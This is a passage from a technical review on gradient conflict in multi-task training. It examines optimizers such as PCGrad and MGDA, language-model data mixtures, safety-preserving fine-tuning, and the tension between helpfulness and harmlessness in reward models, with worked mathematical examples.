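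The measured cosines could also be near zero because of noise. If training drew its batches of 32 at random from the combined data, about 62% would contain no hardness example and most of the others would contain only one, so the hardness gradients would be extremely noisy. The result therefore shows that joint training can do harm even when the measured cosine is near zero, but it doesn't prove that the harm occurred without conflict.

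### Removing the conflict

Changing how the optimizer handles conflicting gradients can test the causal claim more directly. If these conflicts cause much of the harm, optimizers that remove or balance them should produce better models than ordinary training on the sum of the losses. The papers that introduced these optimizers usually reported such improvements. Kurin and colleagues repeated the comparison using the same training procedure for every method. They tuned the regularization and chose models on validation data before reporting test results.

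"In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning" compared the plain sum of the task losses with PCGrad, GradDrop, and two methods that compute weights from the tasks' gradients, MGDA and IMTL. It also tested random loss weights, which ignore conflict. The benchmarks were pairs of overlapping digits, the CelebA attributes, street scenes, and sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks. No method consistently beat the plain sum. On CelebA, PCGrad took about 35 times as long per epoch as the plain sum. On the 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad, MGDA or GradDrop.

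Earlier work had found a clear advantage for PCGrad on the robot tasks. Kurin and colleagues matched PCGrad's performance by training on the plain sum of the losses with standard techniques from single-task reinforcement learning, such as a larger store of past experience and better reward scaling. The earlier advantage may therefore have come from an unstable baseline. Kurin and colleagues also describe a review from the same year in which Xin and colleagues argued that well-chosen fixed loss weights could match specialized optimizers in both training and test performance.

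Royer and colleagues also compared specialized optimizers with fixed weights, some equal and some found by an automated search. These are their average accuracies, in percent, for a small network on DomainNet's six styles and a larger one on eight groups of CelebA attributes:

| Method | DomainNet | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 46.78 | 91.23 |
| Weights found by search | 48.01 | 91.28 |
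| PCGrad | 42.78 | 91.18 |
| CAGrad | 42.82 | 91.27 |
| GradDrop | 42.52 | 91.27 |

The differences on CelebA are too small to favour any method, and a second search procedure found weights that scored only 91.21 on that dataset. On DomainNet, the three methods that act on gradient conflict did about four points worse than equal weights. Royer and colleagues point out that these methods were designed for several tasks on the same images. DomainNet has one task on several kinds of image, so it may be an unfair test.

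When a specialized optimizer does help, it may do so by regularizing training rather than by removing gradient conflicts. Kurin and colleagues found that, on CelebA without regularization, specialized optimizers delayed overfitting much as weight decay did, and that stopping ordinary training early gave comparable results. MGDA and IMTL also ended with a higher training loss than training on the plain sum of the losses. If they helped by removing conflicts, their training loss should have been lower.

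Regularization is only part of the explanation, as Kurin and colleagues acknowledge. Mueller and colleagues found that PCGrad significantly changed test accuracy on four CIFAR-100 tasks, raising it on some and lowering it on others. All four had a higher minimum training loss with PCGrad than with the plain sum, so less thorough training alone can't explain why only some of them improved.

More recent comparisons are mixed. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (Celik, Raimundo and Valera, 2026) compared equal weights with PCGrad, MGDA and three other specialized methods on pairs of image-classification tasks. The paper's method, MOSEL, came closest to the best achievable result on both tasks. MOSEL draws new random loss weights for each batch and feeds them to the later layers of the network, so one trained model can offer many trade-offs between the tasks.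 It doesn't measure or remove gradient conflicts, and on CelebA it took no longer than training with equal weights. The comparison somewhat favours MOSEL because most of the other methods offered only one trade-off.

In contrast, *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) reports a benefit from removing conflicts. On a benchmark with three tasks, projecting the gradients so that none conflicted and then reweighting them gave a higher average AUC than reweighting either the original gradients or those modified by PCGrad. The comparison uses the weighting with the highest average for each method, which may exaggerate small differences. *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (2026) describes the plain sum of losses as often insufficient, but treats random weighting as a key baseline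 because it can match many specialized methods.

One of the larger reported gains is on the alloy data, where R² for hardness rose from 0.761 to 0.855 with PCGrad, while R² for resistivity fell from 0.874 to 0.852. Kang takes this as strong evidence that conflict was harming hardness. But PCGrad also changes how much each task counts, and the joint model reached 0.87 for hardness without PCGrad when there were only 5,000 resistivity samples. The joint model's hardness score was also unstable, with averages from 0.67 to 0.76 in different experiments and standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.10 between runs in two of them. PCGrad may well have helped, but the result doesn't show whether removing conflict or rebalancing the tasks was responsible.

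### What the evidence leaves open

People who think conflict matters can reply that slower optimization is itself harmful. If training ends while the loss is still falling quickly, a model that has learned less will usually do worse on new data too. The same is true when a model sees each training example only about once, because it has little chance to overfit. Most of the experiments described here trained fairly small networks for many epochs, which makes regularization unusually important.

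Test accuracy also combines effects that can cancel out. In the one-parameter example with few target examples, joint training raised the training loss by 0.08 but lowered the loss on new data by 0.16. The auxiliary task stopped the model from fitting the target's training data, but someone who looked only at the loss on new data would miss this interference. A fairer test of conflict would compare joint training with an equally well-regularized single-task model. Royer and colleagues came close to this by tuning the weight decay, learning rate and training length of their single-task models. Joint training still beat some of these models on test data, generally without beating them on training data, so it seems to offer a benefit that ordinary regularization doesn't fully replace.

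The failure of specialized optimizers, such as those that project gradients, doesn't rule out harmful conflict either. These methods can help only if a different sequence of steps would lead to a better model. In the earlier two-parameter example, no setting of the shared parameters suits both objectives, so no optimizer could avoid the harm.

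## Gradient measurements in language models and between alignment objectives

Most of the direct tests in earlier sections used image networks, which have a separate output layer for each task. A language model usually has a single output layer that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), so every objective's gradient can change every parameter. Researchers have measured these gradients during pretraining, reinforcement learning and safety training.

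### Pretraining on several languages or sources

*PiKE* reports gradient cosines from two models trained from scratch, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on web text in six languages and a 750-million-parameter model trained on six kinds of English text, including books, news and forums. The cosines began high and fell during training. Cosines between languages seldom dropped below −0.1, and English and German aligned closely. Cosines between the English sources stayed mostly positive. Minibatch noise pulls cosines towards zero, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the underlying gradients moved apart.

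If gradient conflicts are rare, a method that removes them, such as PCGrad, should make little difference. Consistent with this, PCGrad did about as well as ordinary mixed training in a 270-million-parameter model trained on English and Hindi.

Rare conflict did not mean that the languages could share a model at no cost. These are the perplexities of 1-billion-parameter models after 120,000 training steps, with lower values better:

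| Training text | English | Hindi | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| That language alone | 9.30 | 3.87 | 7.72 |
| Equal mixture of the three | 11.13 | 4.45 | 9.29 |
| Mixture adjusted during training | 9.49 | 5.32 | 13.87 |

Every language did worse in the equal mixture than alone. But every run processed about 31 billion tokens, so each language in the equal mixture had a third of the text it had alone, which could account for the whole difference. Measuring interference would require comparing the mixture with single-language models trained on a third as much text.

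The last row shows results for the method proposed in *PiKE*, which gives more of each batch to tasks with large gradients and little noise. English improved almost to the level of the English-only model, while German became much worse. Because training steps are limited, training more on one objective can hurt another even when their gradients agree, and cosine similarity can't reveal this trade-off.

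For the English sources, whether mixing helped depends on the test. The mixed 750-million-parameter model had a worse average perplexity across the six sources (12.77) than six models that each specialised in one source (11.10). But it answered 46.4% of questions correctly on four reasoning benchmarks, compared with 43.6% for the best specialised model. With 110 million parameters, the best specialised model scored higher on these benchmarks, at 37.2% compared with 36.2% for the mixed model.

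These comparisons don't test whether pairs of languages with higher cosines help each other more, and the perplexities show no sign of that pattern. In the equal mixture, perplexity rose by about 20% for English and German, the closely aligned pair, and by 15% for Hindi. This is only weak evidence against the cosine as a predictor of which languages help each other, because the three languages differ in many other ways.

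### Gradient length in reinforcement learning

*Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) looks at the length of gradients instead of the angle between them. To first order, a gradient step for one task lowers that task's loss by the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient, so a task with a longer gradient should improve faster.

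They trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, drawing equally from every task. One set of runs combined programming, number puzzles, mathematics and questions about financial reports. Another combined three mathematics datasets, from simple arithmetic to hard competition problems. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient length was up to 15 times as large for programming as for mathematics, and up to 33 times as large for simple arithmetic as for the harder datasets.

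Wu and colleagues defined a task's learning gain at a given step as its average reward over the next few steps minus its average over the previous few. Within a task, larger gradients tended to accompany larger gains, but this relationship did not hold across tasks. Programming had the largest gradients in its group but among the smallest gains, and arithmetic improved little after the early part of training even though its gradients remained the largest.

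They then tried sampling tasks with longer gradients more often during training. This lowered average accuracy in five of six comparisons, although it should have raised the average if gradient length indicated how much the model could still improve on a task. In the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics runs, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 99.2% to 99.6%, while accuracy on the hardest dataset fell from 41.4% to 34.2%.

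Reward levels and the lengths of prompts and answers did not explain the differences between tasks, and neither did the size of the advantage, which is how much better an attempt scored than other attempts at the same problem. Part of the explanation may lie in the training algorithm, GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores on that problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, this makes the gradient longer by a factor of 1/√(p(1 − p)). To first order, a step then raises the success rate by

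η√(p(1 − p)) × (squared length of the rescaled gradient)

The square root is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.14 when it succeeds 98% of the time, so the same squared length is worth about a quarter as much on the easy problem. A factor of about four is far too small to explain a 33-fold difference by itself. Noise may also contribute, because it inflates the measured length most when the true gradient is small.

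This experiment checked a gradient measure against an outcome, and the measure failed the check across tasks. But the outcome was improvement within joint training under different ways of sampling tasks. The experiment doesn't compare joint with single-task training, so it can't show whether tasks with large gradients caused negative transfer in the others.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers use alignment training to make a language model behave as they and its users intend. Two common objectives are helpfulness, which means answering requests well, and harmlessness, which means avoiding dangerous or abusive responses, often by refusing. When the two require different responses to the same request, even a larger network can't satisfy both, as with accuracy and fairness.

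Developers often use a reward model to turn people's judgements into a training signal. People choose the better of two responses to a prompt, and the reward model learns to give the chosen response a higher score. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Conflict between objectives can arise in either model or both.

### Safety gradients during fine-tuning

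When companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, a few harmful examples in the data can undo the model's safety training. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) treat this fine-tuning as joint training on the user's task and a safety objective. The provider keeps a small trusted set of harmful prompts with safe answers, usually 100, and computes a safety gradient from it at each step.

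Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the two gradients as they replaced more of the user's data with harmful examples. Their default model was Gemma-3-4B, with about 4 billion parameters, and the default user task was to classify the sentiment of short texts. The last column below shows what one would expect from simple averaging, if the gradients from clean and harmful examples were equally long and at right angles to each other:

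| Harmful share of user data | Measured cosine | Cosine expected from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 25% | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| 50% | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| 75% | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| 100% | −0.16 | −0.16 |

The averages are close to the measurements, so the growing conflict may come almost entirely from the changing mixture of data. Even with entirely harmful data, the cosine was only −0.16, which could mean mild opposition or strong opposition hidden by noise.

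Final safety also got worse as the harmful share increased. Yi and colleagues gave each trained model 1,000 harmful prompts and used another model to count the unsafe responses. When they simply mixed the safety examples into the user's data, 3.1% of responses were unsafe with 5% harmful data and 37.5% with 25%. This matches the direction of the cosines but is a weak test of them. The final results cover only harmful shares from 5% to 25%, so the cosine of 0.02 on clean data has no matching safety result, and 25% is the only share with both measurements. The harmful share also affects both the cosine and final safety. A better test would be to hold that share fixed and check whether runs with lower cosines end up less safe.

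The choice of safety loss affects what a negative cosine means. One version trains the model on the safe answers directly. The other, which the full SafeGrad method uses, penalises any difference between the model's predictions on the trusted prompts and those of the original model. The original model already minimises this second loss, so the safety gradient is zero when fine-tuning begins. Suppose the first step follows the user's gradient g. To first order, the safety gradient then becomes −ηFg, where the matrix F describes how strongly the predictions on the trusted prompts respond to changes in the parameters. If the user's gradient has barely changed, its dot product with the safety gradient is

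−η gᵀFg

which is never positive. With this loss, any user data that changes the model's predictions on those prompts will appear to conflict with safety, including changes that leave its answers just as safe. Yi and colleagues don't specify which loss they used for the table of cosines.

SafeGrad removes the conflict with the same projection as PCGrad, but changes only the user's gradient. When 20% of the data was harmful, simple mixing led to 32.7% unsafe responses. Projection led to 11.7% with the loss that trains on safe answers and 4.4% with the loss based on the original model. Accuracy on the user's task stayed within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning.

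Projection can't be credited with all of that improvement, because SafeGrad also gives safety roughly ten times the weight that simple mixing does. Simple mixing adds 100 safety examples to 1,000 user examples, whereas SafeGrad adds a full safety gradient to every step. Adding the same two gradients without projecting them would separate the effect of projection from that of the extra weight. Projection also failed in one case, with only ten safety examples and 10% harmful data. When the safety loss trained on safe answers, 31.5% of responses were unsafe, compared with 4.6% when the loss was based on the original model. Both versions used projection, so protecting the loss on a few examples was not enough to protect the model's behaviour on new prompts.

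Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, report more conflict between the task and safety gradients. When they fine-tuned a Llama model on the same sentiment dataset, the dot product of the two gradients was negative in a large fraction of steps. They were defending against attacks on the finished model rather than harmful examples in the user's data. Their result seems to contradict the cosine of 0.02 on clean data.

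The two results are compatible for at least two reasons. First, Yi and colleagues report a single cosine for each dataset, while Gao and colleagues counted the sign at each step. A cosine that averaged 0.02 across steps, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would be negative in about 42% of them. Second, the safety objectives differ. NeuronGuard finds the neurons whose activity best distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, sets those neurons to zero and trains the model to refuse harmful prompts anyway. The model has to learn something new, which could conflict with the user's task more than an instruction to stay as safe as before. The studies also used different models.

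When the two gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one at random and projects it, so that the same objective's gradient isn't always the one changed. Gao and colleagues report that attacks on the resulting models almost never succeeded and that the models stayed accurate on the user's task. They plot conflict for only one model and one dataset, so the plot can't show whether more frequent conflict is associated with a worse final trade-off.

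### Methods for balancing alignment objectives

Other researchers have adapted multi-task optimizers to helpfulness and harmlessness. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from MGDA, which takes the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients, using nonnegative weights that sum to 1. When both weights are positive, a small step along this average improves both objectives by the same amount. This is a drawback if one objective has little room left to improve and the other has a lot.

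Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before finding the average. If two gradients are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 10, MGDA improves both objectives equally. Dividing by length makes the second objective improve 10 times as fast as the first, and dividing by squared length makes it 100 times as fast. GAPO therefore favours objectives with long gradients, on the assumption that they have the most left to gain. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption can fail between tasks.

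Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on two sets of human preferences. Higher scores are better:

| Training | Helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Harmless (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Helpful (HH-RLHF) | Harmless (HH-RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | −2.53 | 13.07 |
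| Both, with MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| Both, with GAPO (dividing by length) | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |

Training on either objective alone made the other much worse, which is good evidence of a tension between them in the model's behaviour. On PKU-SafeRLHF, joint training also left both objectives below their single-objective scores. On HH-RLHF, only harmlessness fell below its single-objective score, and the model trained with GAPO scored 3.12 points higher on helpfulness than the one trained for helpfulness alone. Either the harmlessness objective improved helpfulness, or the helpfulness-only run stopped well short of its potential.

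All of these numbers measure outcomes. GAPO computes gradients to choose its steps, but a better final balance between objectives doesn't show how often those gradients conflicted or whether the conflict predicted the balance. To save memory, GAPO uses only the gradients of the model's last layer, so its calculations leave out any conflict in earlier layers.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, replace reward models with direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on pairs of responses by making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Each objective has its own preferences and therefore its own loss. The user gives each objective a weight, and their method, RACO, adds a correction like CAGrad's to the weighted sum of the gradients.

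An unlimited correction could override the user's weights. Suppose the user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2, but the correction gives them 0.1 and 0.9. RACO caps each correction weight at the user's weight for that objective, which gives 0.1 and 0.2, and then rescales the correction to its intended length.

Chen and colleagues prove that if RACO's parameters converge, they converge to a stationary point of the user's weighted loss. Ordinary training on that loss is also meant to reach a stationary point, and the two objectives' gradients can still oppose each other there. RACO can improve the result by reaching a better stationary point or by making more progress in a limited number of steps. Chen and colleagues report better trade-offs than earlier methods in summarisation and safety training, on models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. As with GAPO, the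 improved trade-offs don't measure gradient conflict or test whether measuring it would have predicted the result.

### Reward models trained separately and together

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, compared joint and single-objective training, then examined the internals of the trained networks. They used HH-RLHF, which has separate preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness. From each of six pretrained models, they trained one reward model on the helpfulness preferences, one on the harmlessness preferences and one on both. They repeated this with three random seeds, for a total of 54 reward models.

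For a preferred response with score r⁺ and a rejected one with score r⁻, the training loss is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ converts the difference into a probability. The mixed model was trained on all the preferences used for the two single-objective models, so unlike the mixed models in *PiKE*, it had as much data for each objective as the corresponding single-objective model.

The table shows the percentage of the time each reward model picked the right response on held-out data of the kind it was trained on. The shortfall is the average of the two single-objective accuracies minus the mixed model's accuracy.

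| Pretrained model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 | 6.1 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 | 4.0 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 | 5.9 |

In all six cases, the mixed model did worse than both single-objective models. In the SmolLM2 family, the shortfall shrank from about 6 points to 1 as the models grew. GPT-2 large did not follow this trend, but its mixed results also varied far more between seeds than the others. A shrinking shortfall would make sense if larger models can infer from the prompt which kind of preference applies. The tension caused by limited capacity would then fade with size, leaving only the tension from requests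 on which the two objectives conflict.

The results on public benchmarks are more complicated. XSTest contains dangerous prompts that a model should refuse and innocent prompts that merely sound dangerous:

| Reward model | Correct when it should prefer refusing | Correct when it should prefer answering |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

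The harmlessness-only model preferred refusals almost regardless of the prompt, and the helpfulness-only model preferred answers. Averaged over the two columns, each was right about half the time, which is chance level, while the mixed model was right 75% of the time. The mixed model scored lower on each column than the specialist for that column, but it was the only one of the three that distinguished much between the two kinds of prompt.

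Tanwar and Atanasova also took the items that at least one single-objective model got right and measured the share that the mixed model got right too. This share, called retention, averaged 0.57 on helpfulness benchmarks and 0.62 on harmlessness benchmarks, which they interpret as limited transfer from the single-objective models. But when two of those models have opposite preferences, one of them is right on nearly every item. Retention is then almost the same as the mixed model's accuracy, which was 50% on helpfulness and 61% on harmlessness, so it adds little evidence of its own.

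To look for neurons shared by the objectives, Tanwar and Atanasova ranked neurons by their average activation on each objective's data and kept the top 10%. About half of the selected neurons were the same in the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer. The excess overlap could mean that the two objectives rely on the same neurons. It could also arise because both models started from the same pretrained network and some neurons are probably active on almost any text. Comparing the selected neurons with the most active neurons in the original network would help to separate these explanations.

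Tanwar and Atanasova then tested whether the neurons matter by setting their activations to zero. Removing the harmlessness neurons from the harmlessness-only model lowered its accuracy on harmlessness benchmarks by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness benchmarks. Removing the helpfulness neurons from the helpfulness-only model lowered its helpfulness accuracy by 7 points and raised its harmlessness accuracy by about 5. They conclude that each group of neurons supports its own objective and often suppresses the other.

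A simpler explanation for those mirrored changes is that removing important neurons weakened the models' preferences of any kind, since it also pushed the reward scores towards zero. A model with weaker preferences drifts towards guessing, which lowers accuracy where it was high and raises it where it was low. On XSTest, the harmlessness-only model's accuracy moved towards 50% on both kinds of prompt, falling from 98.7% to 71.2% on those it should refuse and rising from 5.8% to 32.8% on those it should answer. These tests show that the neurons affect the scores, but not that the neurons suppress the opposing objective.

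In the mixed model, removing the shared neurons had by far the largest effect:

| Neurons removed from the mixed model | Change on harmlessness benchmarks | Change on helpfulness benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both objectives | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

The shared neurons may just be the most active ones, since each had to rank in the top 10% twice. Removing other neurons with equally strong activations would be a fairer control than removing the objective-specific groups.

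Tanwar and Atanasova tested for conflict most directly by replacing the shared neurons' activations in the mixed model with those from one single-objective model, and then with those from the other. They scored each pair of replacements +1 if both moved the mixed model's results in the same direction, −1 if they moved them in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness benchmarks, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, while randomly chosen neurons averaged +0.38. If every replacement had some effect, −0.50 means that the two replacements moved the results in opposite directions three quarters of the time. On helpfulness benchmarks, the shared neurons averaged −0.04, close to an even split.

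There is reasonable evidence that the two objectives give the same neurons incompatible roles when the model judges whether to refuse, but very little evidence that they do so elsewhere. All of this evidence comes from activations in finished models. Tanwar and Atanasova did not measure gradients, so their results do not show whether a gradient cosine would have predicted the 6-point shortfall in the smallest SmolLM2 model or the 1-point shortfall in the largest.

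## Whether a measure could detect tension that persists after training

After a model is trained on two objectives, they may still favor different changes to the model. This tension persists when the gradient of the joint loss is zero (a stationary point) but the two objectives' own gradients are nonzero and opposed. The developer of a model that should be both helpful and harmless would want to know whether such tension remains, on which requests, and how much it worsens performance on each objective.

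### What the gradients show when training has stopped

Suppose the training loss is w_A L_A + w_B L_B, with positive weights and no other terms. At a stationary point

w_A g_A + w_B g_B = 0

so either both gradients are zero or they are exactly opposed, with a cosine of −1. No other cosine is possible. A cosine of −1 therefore shows that tension exists but not how much. The relative lengths of the gradients don't help, because their ratio is always w_B/w_A, which the developer chose.

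Chen and colleagues call a point Pareto critical if no small step improves every objective to first order. Equivalently, some weighted average of the gradients is zero there, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. A point where both gradients are zero also qualifies. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) proves that its method reaches Pareto critical points, so the proof doesn't show whether the objectives are in tension there. Persisting tension is also a local property, since distant parameter values might suit both objectives.

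Real training may not reach a stationary point. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) shows that the gradient norm of a 120-million-parameter language model more than doubled towards the end of the run. The cause was an interaction between weight decay, normalization layers and the learning-rate schedule. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) found that GPT-2's gradients hardly shrank even while training was making steady progress. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves that weight decay can leave a network with no useful stationary point. If the outputs don't depend on the overall size of some weights, the task losses can't counteract the effect of weight decay on that size.

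If training stops early, the cosine can be well above −1 despite a real tension. For example, if two objectives have equal weights and gradients of equal length, the cosine is −0.5 when the sum of the gradients is as long as each of them, and 0 when it is 1.41 times as long. Any cosine from the end of training should therefore be reported with the length of the joint gradient. Noise is also a problem, because when both true gradients are zero, the measured cosine reflects only noise.

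### How much the tension costs

To find the size of the tension, ask how far A's loss would fall if training continued from the joint solution on A alone. A small move d changes A's loss by about

g_A·d + ½ d·H_A d

where H_A is the Hessian, or curvature matrix, of L_A. If the curvature is positive in every direction, the best move is d = −H_A⁻¹g_A, and it lowers A's loss by

½ g_A·H_A⁻¹g_A

At (0, 0) in the two-parameter example, g_A = (−1, 0) and the curvature is 1 in both directions, so the formula gives ½, which is exactly how much sharing the model raises A's loss. With a weight of ⅓ on B, training ends at (½, 0), where the formula is also exact and gives ⅛ for A and 1⅛ for B. Optimization theory uses the same quantity. *Newton Meets Marchenko-Pastur* (2024) defines the Newton decrement as the square root of g·H⁻¹g and notes that, for a certain class of functions, it gives an upper bound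 on how far a loss is above its minimum.

Gradients alone can't determine how far objective A's loss is above its minimum. Suppose the loss depends on one parameter x and equals ½k(x − 1/k)². At x = 0, its gradient has length 1 for every positive k, but the loss is 1/(2k) above its minimum, which is 0.005 if k is 100 and 50 if k is 0.01.

The formula is hard to apply to large networks. A's loss can be nearly flat in some directions, or curve downwards, even at a minimum of the joint loss. Along a nearly flat direction, a tiny error in the gradient produces a huge estimate of how much joint training raises A's loss. Adding a constant to the curvature prevents this, but the estimate then depends partly on the constant chosen.

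### How a third term can hide the tension

Alignment training often includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Write g_R for the gradient of this penalty and w_R for its weight. At a stationary point

w_A g_A + w_B g_B = −w_R g_R

so the two objectives only have to balance the penalty together. Their gradients can point in similar directions, both away from the starting model, while the penalty holds the parameters in place.

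In the two-parameter example, adding ½x² + ½(y − 4)² to the joint loss penalises distance from the starting point (0, 4). Training then ends at (0, 4/3), where the gradients are (−1, 4/3) and (1, 4/3) and their cosine is 0.28. Doubling the penalty moves the end point to (0, 2) and raises the cosine to 0.60. The conflict over x has not changed, but someone who looked only at the cosine would think the objectives were compatible.

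The cost formula now gives 1.39 for A, of which 0.89 comes from the penalty and 0.5 from the disagreement over x. Comparing with A alone is also tricky. With the same penalty, A alone finishes with a loss of 2.13, which is worse than its 1.39 in joint training, because B had been helping to pull y away from its starting value. If A's weight is doubled when it trains alone, so that the total weight on the objectives is the same as in joint training, A's loss is 0.94 and the cost of joint training is 0.44. An objective can therefore have a positive transfer gain and still be in tension with its partner.

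Another remedy is to remove the component of each gradient along g_R. The weighted remainders must cancel, and in this example they are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). But this test can indicate tension where there is none. Let L_A = ½(x − 1)² and L_B = ½(y − 1)², with a penalty of ½x² + ½y². Training ends at (½, ½), where the remainders are exactly opposed, although x would end at ½ with or without B.

### A model that should both refuse and comply

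Consider one kind of prompt, such as a request for instructions on picking a lock, to which A's training data always respond with a refusal and B's always with an answer. Let p be the probability that the model refuses, and let p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the model's logit, or raw score, for refusing. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the required response:

L_A = −ln p

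L_B = −ln(1 − p)

The gradients with respect to z are p − 1 for A and p for B. With equal weights they cancel at p = ½, where they are −½ and ½. Each loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, although training on either objective alone could bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero. The trained model refuses at random half the time, which neither objective would produce alone. The curvature of each loss at this point is ¼, so the formula for excess loss gives ½. This is less than the actual 0.69 because the losses are not quadratic.

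Now suppose these prompts make up 1% of the data, and on the other 99% both objectives require the same harmless answer. Give the model a second parameter, the logit for that answer. If training stops when the model gives the right answer to harmless prompts 98% of the time, the average gradients are

g_A = (−0.005, −0.0198)

g_B = (0.005, −0.0198)

and their cosine is 0.88. On the disputed prompts alone, it is −1. The dispute adds only 0.007 to each objective's average loss and takes half a percentage point off its accuracy, which could easily pass for variation between training runs.

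Further training would eventually shrink the second entry and bring the average cosine down to −1. Even then, about 72% of random batches of 32 prompts would contain no disputed prompt, so they would not show the tension.

### Cases that defeat the usual measures

Tension can be hard to detect for reasons other than rare prompts. The table lists what the usual measures would show in four cases where two aims call for different behaviour.

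| Case | Gradient cosine and sign agreement | Lookahead affinity | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context lets the model satisfy both objectives | Undefined, or pure noise | Undefined or near zero | Near zero |
| Sampled rewards don't vary | Undefined | Zero | Negative, or zero if the objective can't learn alone |
| The conflict affects rare prompts | Can resemble agreement | Can be positive | Slightly negative on average |
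| An aim has no training loss | Nothing to compare | Nothing to compare | Measurable only with a separate test |

Suppose A's training prompts all begin with a formal instruction and B's don't. The model can satisfy both objectives by refusing after the instruction and complying without it. Both losses and their gradients then approach zero, and joint training does no measurable harm. This is fine if the context matters, for example because it identifies the user as a doctor. But if the instruction only reflects how the two datasets were formatted, the model has learned two incompatible habits, and its behaviour on a prompt with mixed cues is hard to predict. Swapping the formats and recomputing both losses would expose this reliance on formatting.

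A real trade-off between objectives can disappear when training takes legitimate context into account, such as the type of question. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) trained language agents on sub-goals that conflict by construction, because some favour brevity and a thorough answer that combines several facts is longer and comes later. Training on pairwise preferences for quieter behaviour cut performance on questions that needed such answers by nearly a third. A reward that depended on the type of question improved results on all four sub-goals at once.

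In reinforcement learning, a gradient can also vanish because rewards don't vary. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 for refusing and B gives 1 for complying. If p is the probability of refusing, the gradients of the two expected rewards with respect to its logit are p(1 − p) and −p(1 − p). With equal weights they cancel at every p, so training doesn't push the model away from whatever it did before. If A has slightly more weight, p moves towards 1, and B's gradient almost vanishes even though B receives almost no reward.

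Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version. For a given prompt, the length of the expected reward's gradient is at most

6 × (response length) × γ × s^(2/3)

where s is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses and γ is the greatest sensitivity of its logits to its parameters. As s approaches zero, so does the gradient, even if the reward is far from its best value. In three of the seven text-generation datasets that Razin and colleagues examined, many prompts had poor rewards that hardly varied. Such prompts are therefore common enough to matter.

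Sampling makes the problem worse. GRPO sets every advantage to zero when all the sampled responses to a prompt earn the same reward. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the only gradient then comes from the drift penalty, if there is one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts, and found that the penalty dominated the updates.

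If a model refuses a prompt with probability 0.99 and GRPO samples eight responses, about 92% of groups contain only refusals, and neither objective has a reward gradient in those groups. The cosine between the two gradients is then undefined, and software that records it as 0 would make the objectives look unrelated.

Anyone who reports a cosine between reward gradients should therefore also report the share of prompts on which the reward varies, as defined in *SCOPE-RL* (2026). *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) reports that the share of prompts with no gradient differs substantially between tasks, so two tasks with equal weights can have very unequal effects on the update. A cross-entropy gradient for a chosen response avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the model samples. At p = 0.99, the gradient of B's cross-entropy loss is 0.99, even if the model almost never samples the response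 that B rewards. Retraining on B alone may miss the conflict. If the starting model nearly always refuses, it can't learn B from its own samples either, and the transfer gain is close to zero.

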